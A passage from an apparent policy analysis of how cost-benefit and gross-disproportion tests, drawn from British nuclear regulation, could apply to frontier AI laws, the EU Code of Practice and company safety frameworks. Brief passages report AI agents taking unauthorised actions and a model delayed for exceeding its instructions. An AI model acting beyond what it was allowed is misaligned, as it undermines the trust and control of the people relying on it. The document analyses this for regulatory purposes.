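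Another approach is to look for a measure that does reasonably well whichever forecast is right. Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, tests each option in many scenarios and looks for the conditions in which it fails. One simple way to compare the options is by regret, the difference between an option's cost and that of the best option in the same scenario. Here the developer could also withhold its model, which would cost $20 billion a year and remove the whole risk. Costs include the expected harm that remains:

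| Option | Regret if the chance is 0.005% | Regret if it is 0.3% | Regret if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $1 billion | $80 billion |
| Adopt the safeguards | $1 billion | $0 | $14 billion |
| Withhold the model | $20 billion | $18 billion | $0 |

The safeguards have the smallest worst regret, $14 billion, a result that doesn't require estimating how likely each scenario is. Withholding the model would be the best option under maximin, which considers only the worst outcome. The regret method's weakness is that its result depends on which scenarios someone chooses. If the highest chance in those scenarios were 20% instead of 10%, the safeguards' worst regret would be $48 billion, and withholding the model would have the smallest worst regret.

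A developer can also pay for information before it decides. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is equally likely to be 0.3% or 0.005%. Buying the $1 billion safeguards now gives an expected net benefit of $17 million a year. If a study revealed the true probability, the developer could buy them only if the risk were high, which would raise the expected net benefit to $500 million a year. The study is therefore worth up to $483 million. If the safeguards cost only $10 million, the study would be worth nothing, because they would be worth buying at either probability. Di Francesco and colleagues similarly find that testing welds is worth most where the result could change the decision, which isn't always where the uncertainty is greatest.

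The new evidence in the first table came from a study of this kind, in which Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had mid-2025 AI models, several of which lacked their biological safeguards. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks, but 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The range of their forecasts also narrowed considerably, though they had seen each other's answers as well as the results.

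Such evidence goes out of date quickly. The trial tested models that are now more than a year old. Waiting for a study is safe only if the developer withholds the model or limits access to it in the meantime.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether AI has begun to help novices. The forecasters said they would raise their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the others did. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would only about double their estimate, because an outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one and whether they can obtain the materials. Police and intelligence agencies know more about those factors than AI developers do, and records of orders that DNA companies refused would also help in estimating them.

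The best evidence of a safeguard's effect would be the record of real attempts to get past it, including those that succeeded. Developers hold most of that information. They could also report how many unauthorised actions their AI agents take and how many tasks the agents perform, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks imply a very different risk from ten in a billion.

Some of the forecasts can be scored in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to check whether people who predict accurately over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. If they do, regulators would have a reason to give one group's views more weight. The check would be indirect, because nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

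## Whether gross disproportion has caused wasteful spending in nuclear power

British nuclear operators have applied the gross disproportion test to rare disasters for decades, so their experience is the best available evidence of how the test affects safety spending. In 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was a central reason.

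*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) says that when operators and regulators apply ALARP, they sometimes concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable", so they keep demanding less risk even when the benefit is negligible. But the review praises the industry's safety record and says the taskforce has no intention of weakening nuclear safety.

### The taskforce's cases

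Two of the taskforce's examples come from the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design. During the assessment, the designers added fine filters to the exhausts of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. The taskforce calls this change expensive and puts the cut in emissions at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

The same reactor keeps its spent fuel in a pool on the operating deck, as boiling water reactors normally do. Some inspectors objected, citing as relevant good practice a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives included dual lifting systems, major changes to the building, and ramps. One ramp needed a 230-metre structure and would have meant redesigning the whole site. Some of these options would have increased the risk. The regulator eventually accepted the original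 design, so only the time and money spent on the argument were wasted.

The operator of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did push back, successfully arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility. This saved about £94 million and nine months.

The taskforce doesn't cite its evidence for these cases, partly because it wanted people to speak openly. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the figures.

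### Five causes of overspending

The legal test is only one of the causes that the taskforce names. Another is the set of numerical targets used by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety. Most of these targets have a level that a new plant should meet and a stricter "objective", beyond which inspectors don't normally press for more. For radiation from normal operation, ONR derived the objective for people living off the site as follows:

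1. HSE treats a 1 in a million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable.
2. The standard model of radiation assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. One millisievert (mSv), a unit of dose, adds about 1 in 20,000 to a person's chance of dying from cancer.
3. The dose that adds 1 in a million is therefore 0.02 mSv a year.

A single transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times that dose. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The objective isn't a legal limit, but the taskforce found that operators and inspectors treat it as a target. A 2006 revision of the nuclear safety principles lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had been falling, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

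Standards of good practice can tighten in the same way. If the newest plant has an extra safety feature, inspectors may come to expect it at the next one. Operators tend to follow such expectations closely because they see this as the easiest way to get approval, and some call it "regulatory good practice".

Operators are also reluctant to challenge regulators. Many believe that adding a precaution takes less effort than arguing against it. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, because it thought the regulator wouldn't like the idea, though the regulator said nobody had asked about it. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial reason to challenge regulators.

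Operators do not make much use of CBA either. Nuclear engineers routinely calculate how much a measure lowers the risk of an accident, but they seldom compare the result with the cost. Most ALARP assessments rely on qualitative arguments instead.

The taskforce considered the case law on gross disproportion inconsistent, citing the Supreme Court's "unjustified gloss" remark, and said other countries don't use the test. It recommended replacing it by law with a test of what is proportionate. Companies and regulators would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The taskforce also wanted risks at or below the broadly acceptable level to count as ALARP unless there were strong reasons against it.

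### How much of the waste the test explains

The ratio of a measure's cost to its benefit can separate the effect of gross disproportion from the other causes. With a disproportion factor (DF) of 10, there are three possibilities:

| Cost ÷ benefit | CBA | Gross disproportion | Does the test cause overspending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Adopt | Required | No, the measure is worth its cost |
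| 1 to 10 | Reject | Required | Yes |
| Above 10 | Reject | Not required | No, the company could refuse |

The taskforce doesn't give a price for the filters, but a rough calculation shows how little the test would have required the company to spend on them. If the legal limit in question is the public's limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters lower a person's annual dose by 0.0001 mSv. On the standard model, this cuts the annual risk of death by 1 in 200 million. If 100,000 people received the full reduction every year for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.03 expected deaths, worth £60,000 at £2 million a life. At a DF of 10, the company could refuse any filters that cost more than £600,000. The taskforce reports that the DF is 1 at plants that already meet the objective, so the threshold there would be £60,000.

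The ramp fails the test too. The taskforce itself calls the alternatives to the original design "grossly disproportionate", so existing law already allowed the company to refuse them. The Atomic Weapons Establishment likewise made its £94 million saving without a change in the law. None of these cases shows that the test forced a company to overspend.

Measures that cost four or five times their benefit would be better evidence against gross disproportion, and there may be many of them. They are less striking than a 230-metre ramp, so a taskforce looking for memorable examples would probably pass over them. The cases therefore show that something else caused the most extreme waste, but not that the test adds little cost.

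The test could still contribute to that waste indirectly. Because no court has fixed the DF, a company can't be sure how much safety spending the law requires. It may overspend to avoid breaking the law, since overspending risks only money, which it may be able to recover from customers or taxpayers. A clearer test would reduce the fear of breaking the law, even if it kept the same weighting towards safety.

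American experience also suggests that the DF isn't the main problem, since an open-ended duty to reduce risk can attract the same complaint without a multiplier. The international standard for radiation is "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. ONR considers ALARA broadly equivalent to ALARP, but ALARA has no gross disproportion test. A presidential order nevertheless signalled an intention to move away from ALARA, and in July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop it.

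If such a duty were removed altogether and only a dose limit remained, an operator just below the limit would have no general reason to reduce doses further. At the British public limit of 1 mSv a year, the standard model gives a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death, 50 times the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable. Some reductions below that limit are cheap and well worth making.

### Reforms since March 2026

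The UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its plan for gross disproportion is more cautious than the taskforce's. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), ministers promised to define the term in legislation. They planned to consult by summer 2026 and finalise any changes by the end of the year, while maintaining the current level of protection. The document's summary of the case law gets the comparison backwards, describing the test as whether a measure's benefit is grossly disproportionate to its cost, and this error is an argument for a clear definition.

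A definition could preserve most of the weighting towards safety or remove nearly all of it, depending on the wording. The definition would apply to the nuclear industry, whereas Nail expected the taskforce's original proposal to have important effects on health and safety law well beyond that industry. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) also includes a promise to clarify how proportionality applies "in nuclear". If the new definition were weaker than the general law, nuclear operators would have a lighter duty than chemical plant operators, which would be hard to justify by the size of the hazard.

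ONR has moved faster on the numerical targets, which it can change without new legislation. In July 2026 it consulted on a revision of its safety assessment principles (ONR, 2026). The targets would become "risk indicators", and the objectives would become "regulatory focus levels". Once a plant meets these levels, inspectors should not seek further improvements. The off-site level for normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the level for employees who don't work with radiation would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv.

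On the standard model, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times the figure behind the old objective. To set the new level, ONR considered actual doses around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured, rather than a revised estimate of the danger. The legal duty to reduce risk still applies below the new level, but inspectors would spend their time elsewhere.

ONR also said it would update the framework again after hearing from a government panel on tolerable risk. The panel was due to report by June. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some of the promised clarifications, including risk definitions, were more than 90 days late. The Centre for British Progress, which tracked the reforms, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. ONR did publish a policy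 on relevant good practice that month, in which it emphasises that the law doesn't prescribe such practice.

By then Britain had a new prime minister and chancellor, but the programme continued. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) gives the end of 2027 as the deadline for all the reforms, subject to legislation. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported in late November that the target was the same and that delays were still a concern. A committee of MPs also said the industry's success depends partly on regulatory reform (*MPs Call For UK To End Uncertainty With New Nuclear Roadmap*, nuclear-news, 2026). It is unclear whether the promised consultation on gross disproportion has opened.

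### Whether society's gain should count

ALARP doesn't explicitly count what society gains from the activity that creates a risk. The taskforce estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. If a safety measure delays the reactor, the assessment doesn't count the extra emissions from the delay.

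Counting the carbon emitted because of a delay could reverse a decision. Suppose a measure would cost the company £200 million, including the cost of postponed income, and prevent £25 million of harm. The cost is 8 times the benefit, so at a disproportion factor of 10 the company must adopt the measure. Suppose the measure would delay the reactor by three months, and gas plants would emit an extra 1.2 million tonnes of carbon in that time. At an illustrative £100 a tonne, those emissions would cost society another £120 million. The company could then refuse the measure, because the ratio would rise to 12.8.

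In the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Lizzi Collinge, an MP with two nuclear power stations in her constituency, made a complaint of this kind about the closure of two reactors in 2022, during an energy crisis. Paul Fyfe, a director at ONR, said the regulator doesn't currently take energy security into account. The government intends to change the law so that the regulator can consider national security, climate and economic growth.

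The case for counting these effects is strongest when the delay causes deaths. Burning gas harms people's health, and those people have as much claim to protection as a reactor's neighbours. But if their deaths were added to the cost side, a test with a DF of 10 would require a measure that prevented one expected death from radiation even if it caused nine from air pollution. It would make more sense to subtract those deaths from the safety benefit before applying the factor, as HSE already does when a measure moves a risk from one group to another.

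Society's gain from a reactor also depends on what would otherwise supply the electricity. If wind farms would fill the gap instead of gas plants, most of the carbon loss in the example disappears and the company must adopt the measure after all. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the taskforce never made this comparison. The taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. Stirling and Johnstone believe other low-carbon options are generally cheaper and faster. Whether or not they are right, a regulator couldn't measure the gain from a reactor without comparing it with the alternatives.

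The taskforce says that government should consider wider benefits when it decides how much risk is tolerable, and HSE's guidance allows this. But the taskforce's proposed test would also have companies and regulators ask whether each measure might prevent a desirable activity. It is safer to leave this weighing to government. Ministers can weigh the benefits in public and set one standard, whereas a company that can cite them in every case has a reason to exaggerate them every time.

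### Other objections to the reform

*Fingleton Review Comment*, by the think tank Policy Exchange, objects to the pressure that the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, put on regulators when he told them to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping their individual decisions independent. An inspector who knows that the government wants a reactor quickly may find it harder to reject one. A government is entitled to decide how much risk the country should accept, but this government has its own interest in that decision because it also promotes nuclear power and depends on the industry for its nuclear deterrent.

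Stirling and Johnstone also question the evidence that British practice is "overly cautious". They argue that ALARP developed because nuclear accidents can have severe and lasting consequences, and that events have often confirmed risks that officials at first denied. This is a good reason to demand better evidence for the taskforce's cases. It is a weaker defence of the filters, since someone can accept that radiation is dangerous and still doubt that the filters were worth the money.

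Even the filter calculation could be incomplete, because it compares the reduction with a limit on ordinary exposure. If the filters would also trap radioactive dust after an accident in the fuel handling area, the calculation would have to include that benefit.

Other precautions that look excessive can have sound engineering reasons. Collinge complained that operators had to show that a reactor's control rods could shut it down in a 1 in 10,000-year earthquake without help from the backup systems, which use nitrogen and boron. But an earthquake could disable several systems at once, and multiplying their separate chances of failure would then make the reactor look much safer than it is.

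Fyfe told the committee that ONR follows international good practice in such matters, but he accepted some of the criticism. A survey of ONR's culture a few years earlier had found that staff sometimes looked for perfection instead of what was good enough. Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer on the taskforce, said the group was describing a problem with the whole system, not blaming regulators alone.

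Some of the wasteful spending has nothing to do with ALARP. At Winfrith, a site in Dorset, an approved plan for removing asbestos was withdrawn because the regulator changed. The operator had to obtain a second licence for the same work, which the taskforce says cost about £8.5 million in all. *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) puts the cost of protecting fish at Hinkley Point C at more than $926 million. The requirement to protect them came from planning and environmental approvals, so redefining gross disproportion would not have removed it.

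### What carries over to AI

The lesson of the nuclear cases is more about good practice than about the disproportion factor. An AI regulator that copied one developer's safeguards into its expectations for everyone could repeat the mistake made over Sizewell B's lift limit. If a regulator had made Anthropic's first, costly filter compulsory, developers might have kept paying for it after Anthropic found a much cheaper design. A regulator would do better to specify how many attacks a filter must stop and let developers find the cheapest way to stop them.

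Frontier AI has little established practice, so a regulator could still prevent a ratchet. It could publish a level of risk below which inspectors would stop asking for further reductions, as ONR now proposes, and tighten that level only when the estimated danger changed. If it instead followed the 2006 approach to dose objectives, a developer that voluntarily did better than required would make the rules stricter for itself and its competitors. The taskforce also wants regulators to appoint someone outside each project team to challenge overly cautious decisions. An AI regulator could easily do the same, and have that person also challenge decisions that weren't cautious enough.

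But the evidence of excessive caution in nuclear power applies less well to AI. Anyone can show that the reactor filters achieve little in normal operation, because decades of research link radiation doses to cancer. No established relationship links an AI model's test results to the number of people it might kill. A nuclear plant may be spending heavily to reduce a risk already known to be tiny, while an AI developer usually can't show that its risk is tiny. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, gross disproportion would therefore require more of it than of a nuclear operator with the same true level of risk.

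The dispute over society's gain would also be harder to settle for AI. Engineers can predict how much electricity a reactor will produce, but nobody can say with similar confidence how many diseases a new model will help cure. If developers could count such benefits against each safeguard, an optimistic forecast might justify leaving out almost any safeguard. A regulator could still count losses supported by good evidence, such as medical research that a filter has slowed.

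### Evidence that would settle the question

To find out how much gross disproportion costs, researchers would need a random sample of safety measures from nuclear projects, including measures that nobody complained about. For each one, they would record the cost, the expected benefit and why the operator adopted it. A DF of 10 could directly explain, at most, the spending on measures that cost between 1 and 10 times their benefit. If most of the waste came from measures that cost more than 10 times their benefit, most of it would have other causes, and researchers could use interviews to find out how often fear of breaking an unclear law was one of them.

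A comparison between countries would help too. Regulators in different countries assess the same reactor design, and some of them apply ALARA without gross disproportion. Researchers could list the changes that each regulator's assessment led to and estimate what each change cost. If British assessments added far more changes with cost-to-benefit ratios between 1 and 10, that would be strong evidence against the test.

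The reforms could provide a natural experiment if they don't all happen at once. ONR plans to publish its revised principles by the end of 2026. If the legal definition comes later, any fall in costs between the two would point to the targets and guidance as the cause. The effect on costs would be visible within a few projects, but the effect on safety could take decades to measure because serious accidents are so rare. In the meantime, researchers would have to watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as equipment failures and near misses.

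## What AI laws and company frameworks require, and how competition affects it

The main AI laws have no legal test for comparing cost with risk. British nuclear operators have one, though lawyers disagree about what it means. The European Union requires companies to keep risks acceptable and doesn't mention cost. California and New York require large developers to write their own safety rules and follow them.

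| Law or code | What the company must do | May it weigh cost? | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Reduce risks as far as technically feasible, to an acceptable level | Unclear | The company documents its risk management and tests the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Unclear | The company shows that it follows the Code or complies in another way |
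| EU Code of Practice | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Unclear | The company justifies its decision in writing |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The company decides | The company discloses its framework and risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The company decides | The same, and the state must prove any violation |

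### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 9 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's lives, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at university. A frontier model isn't automatically a high-risk system, but a company can use one to build such a system. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires measures that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable". The company must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Taken literally, the design requirement is stricter than gross disproportion, because a measure can be technically feasible and still cost a thousand times its benefit.

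The article also has softer wording. It covers only risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design or by providing technical information, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" in how companies implement the measures. A company could argue that an enormously expensive safeguard isn't a reasonable way to reduce a small risk.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, studied the drafts of this article. The European Commission had proposed that companies reduce risks "as far as possible", which did not let them consider cost. European rules on medical devices use the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that interpreted the phrase much like ALARP, and the standard's European version then ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when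 manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep any cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. Forbidding companies to consider cost may therefore just lead them to hide their cost-benefit analysis from the regulator.

The final text of Article 9 is a compromise between the European Parliament's draft and the Council's. Legislators took "technically feasible" from the Parliament and the limit to risks that can be "reasonably" mitigated from the Council. They left out the Parliament's phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and its proposal to weigh measures against a system's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought "technically feasible" would work only if other parts of the article brought in reasonableness. Several phrases that do so survived, including "reasonably foreseeable" risks and "appropriate and targeted" measures. But the article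 doesn't mention cost, so a court or regulator may have to decide how far a company can cite it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP as a "third way", because it lets companies consider cost but gives more weight to risk. They also draw on negligence law, where courts consider how likely and severe a harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the activity's usefulness. For example, turning down an electrosurgical device until it no longer works would remove the benefit along with the risk. HSE's version of ALARP gives little weight to lost usefulness, so anyone adapting it for Europe would have to decide whether to count that loss.

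Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that AI companies have a financial interest in resolving doubts in favour of cheaper measures. Engineers also have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. They therefore want regulators and affected groups to help set the standard.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* quotes its central requirement, that companies "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". This wording doesn't specify how much a company must do.

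A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs must do the following:

1. Define tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached.
2. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method.
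3. Add a safety margin, since tests can miss an ability and attackers can get around a safeguard.
4. Develop, sell or use the model only if its risks are acceptable. Otherwise the developer must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.
5. Send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would stop being valid.

The Code's rule is the closest of the four to a fixed risk limit, but each developer proposes its own limit and can use a label such as "moderate" instead of a probability. The acceptance rule doesn't mention cost. A developer might try to count a model's benefits when it defines "acceptable", and the AI Office would have to decide whether to allow that.

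The Code does call for proportionality, but between effort and risk, so a more dangerous model needs closer scrutiny and fuller documentation. Cost matters more in choosing a method, because the Code encourages developers to find more efficient safeguards that work at least as well. It also offers smaller companies simpler ways to comply, whereas HSE ignores a company's size.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion when a model is ready for release.

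Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign still have the legal duty and must demonstrate compliance in another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

### California and New York

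Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires each of them to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

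The law doesn't say how safe a model has to be. A developer could base its framework on cost-benefit analysis, gross disproportion or a fixed limit, and would comply as long as it followed what it had written. The law's introductory findings say that safety will partly depend on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this is a statement of intent, not a duty. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch".

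New York originally went further. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the first version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". If courts had interpreted "unreasonable" as they do in negligence cases, they would have considered the cost of precautions. The amended law drops this prohibition and the requirement for a yearly independent audit.

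The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. In that case the state would have to prove the breach, whereas a British employer has to prove that a missing precaution wasn't reasonably practicable.

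These penalties are small compared with the cost of some safeguards. If a developer promised the $200 million filter from the earlier example and then dropped it, the maximum fine for a first violation would be 0.5% of what it saved in a year. Bad publicity could cost it more. But a developer can avoid the fine by promising less, as long as it publishes a justification for any material change to its framework.

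### What the company frameworks say

The American laws are therefore only as strict as the frameworks that companies write. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the frameworks in force in November 2025, including Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. All three call for stronger safeguards at set capability thresholds, but none states a numerical limit on residual risk or a ratio of cost to benefit at which a safeguard becomes too expensive.

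Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's requires stronger protection as models become more capable, and Google DeepMind's has a governance body decide whether the case for a model's safety is adequate. Each works like a limit, because a model that fails the test shouldn't be released. But words such as "sufficiently" and "adequate" let cost influence the decision without anyone having to say so.

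*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close many of the gaps without new research.

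Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders can infer it only from the safeguards the company chooses, and they can't tell whether it stopped adding safeguards because the model was safe enough or because the next one was expensive. They also can't easily tell whether the company has broken its own framework, which makes the American laws harder to enforce.

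Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Some weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

The scores depend on the authors' choice of criteria. The authors are from SaferAI, the organisation behind much of the risk management framework that Campos and colleagues proposed, and they use that framework as their standard. They also judged what companies had written rather than what the companies did, so a company with a vague framework could still have careful engineers, or the reverse. The finding on risk tolerance is more robust than the exact percentages, because Collman and colleagues independently found no stated limits on residual risk in the five frameworks they reviewed.

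### The decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to identify a company's rule from one decision. Beaumont reported that the company delayed the model in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

A bar sounds like a fixed limit, but balancing persistence against unauthorised behaviour sounds more like a cost-benefit comparison, because persistence also makes a model more useful. Even return on investment could justify the delay, because a model that exceeds its instructions could drive away customers who want to trust an AI agent with their email or their company's code.

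The cost of the delay may also have been modest. OpenAI's existing models were still on sale, so it lost only the extra income GPT-6.1 would have earned during the delay and any customers who left for good. A stronger test of the rule would be a model that narrowly failed and would take a year to fix, while a rival was about to release something better.

### Marginal risk when rivals have no safeguard

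In the earlier example, a $200 million filter halves a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. That chance is a marginal risk, so it depends on how much help an attacker could get from rival models.

Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter, and 80% of those attacks would happen with the rival's model anyway. The first model now adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of an attack, and its filter lowers this to 1 in 10,000. The filter's expected benefit falls from $50 million a year to $10 million. Its cost is now 20 times its benefit instead of four times, so the developer could refuse it even with a disproportion factor of 10.

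If a limit of 1 in 10,000 applied only to added risk, the filtered model would also go from five times over the limit to meeting it after the rival's release, even though nobody would be safer than before.

The company may have as much financial reason to keep the filter as before, even when most of the filter's benefit to society has disappeared, because it still avoids blame for any attack that moves to the rival's model.

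If every developer measures risk this way, each can reject a safeguard that would be well worth having if they all adopted it. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, an attack would kill a million people, and attackers can switch freely:

| Developers with a filter | Annual chance of an attack | Expected benefit a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 | None | None |
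| One | 1 in 1,000 | None | $200 million |
| Both | 1 in 2,000 | $5 billion | $400 million |

Either developer's filter would achieve nothing alone, but together they are worth more than 12 times their cost. A regulator should therefore assess a safeguard as a requirement on both developers.

California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk partly avoid this problem. They exclude information that people could already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore excuse a dangerous answer if a textbook has similar information, but not if only a rival's chatbot does.

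The EU Code uses a rival's model as a baseline in one place. Its security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model than the one available free. But it also means that one company can remove another's duty to meet those requirements by releasing a more capable model for download.

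OpenAI's framework has a more cautious version. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's version 2.2 also allowed weaker safeguards in that case. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards fall over time. OpenAI's requirement to keep stronger safeguards than its rival slows that decline but doesn't prevent it, because a company can keep lowering its standards as its rival does and still stay slightly ahead.

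### The competition argument

Marginal risk concerns attackers who switch to another model, but customers, investors and researchers can also switch to another developer. If a strict rule makes a careful developer's models slower, more expensive or later to market, a less careful developer may benefit, and the total risk could rise.

As an illustration, suppose two developers each have half the market, and the risk from each depends on how much people use its models. If everyone used the careful developer's models, the annual chance of a catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000. If everyone used the careless developer's models, it would be 10 in 10,000. A new rule would halve the risk from any developer that follows it:

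| Case | Careful developer's share | Total annual risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 50% | 5.5 |
| Rule for the careful developer, no customers leave | 50% | 5.25 |
| Rule for the careful developer, some customers leave | 40% | 6.2 |
| Rule for both developers | 50% | 2.75 |

In this example, applying the rule to one developer increases total risk if that developer's market share falls by more than about 2.6 percentage points. This threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is. If the careless developer were only twice as dangerous as the careful one, the rule would still reduce total risk after the careful developer's share fell to 40%.

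There is some evidence that competition can weaken safety standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite a January 2023 news report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, so that OpenAI wouldn't outcompete it. A change like this could also affect other companies, because a regulator that relies on industry practice may accept the lower standard as normal.

But the argument is easy to abuse, since any developer can think of itself as the careful one. It is also much weaker for cheap safeguards. A filter that adds 1% to computing costs is unlikely to lose a developer many customers unless it blocks their work, whereas a six-month delay might. A developer that cites competition should therefore have to say how many customers it would lose by adopting a particular measure, and to which competitors.

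### Replies to the competition argument

The most direct reply is to apply the same rule to every developer. In the example, this halves the total risk and gives customers less reason to switch developers. The EU's duties cover companies that sell advanced models in its market, wherever they are based. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, so the AI Office could in principle compare all of them directly.

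The American laws do less to put competitors on equal terms. They hold every large developer to its own framework, so the company that promises most has the strictest duty. A common minimum, such as the prohibition that New York removed, would protect careful developers from competitors with weaker frameworks. Even then, a state or EU rule can't bind a foreign developer that doesn't operate there or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

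Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down or adopt the same safeguards. Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared capability limits would need such an agreement. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so developers that jointly delayed their models could face lawsuits from customers.

The risk of such a lawsuit could make company lawyers wary even of talks about safety. A legal safety standard would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies can obey it without making agreements with each other.

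A developer can also limit the competitive disadvantage by using its most expensive safeguards only for its riskiest tasks. If extra checks make a task 100 times as expensive, but only one task in a thousand needs them, the average cost of a task rises by about 10%. If one task in a hundred needs them, the average cost roughly doubles.

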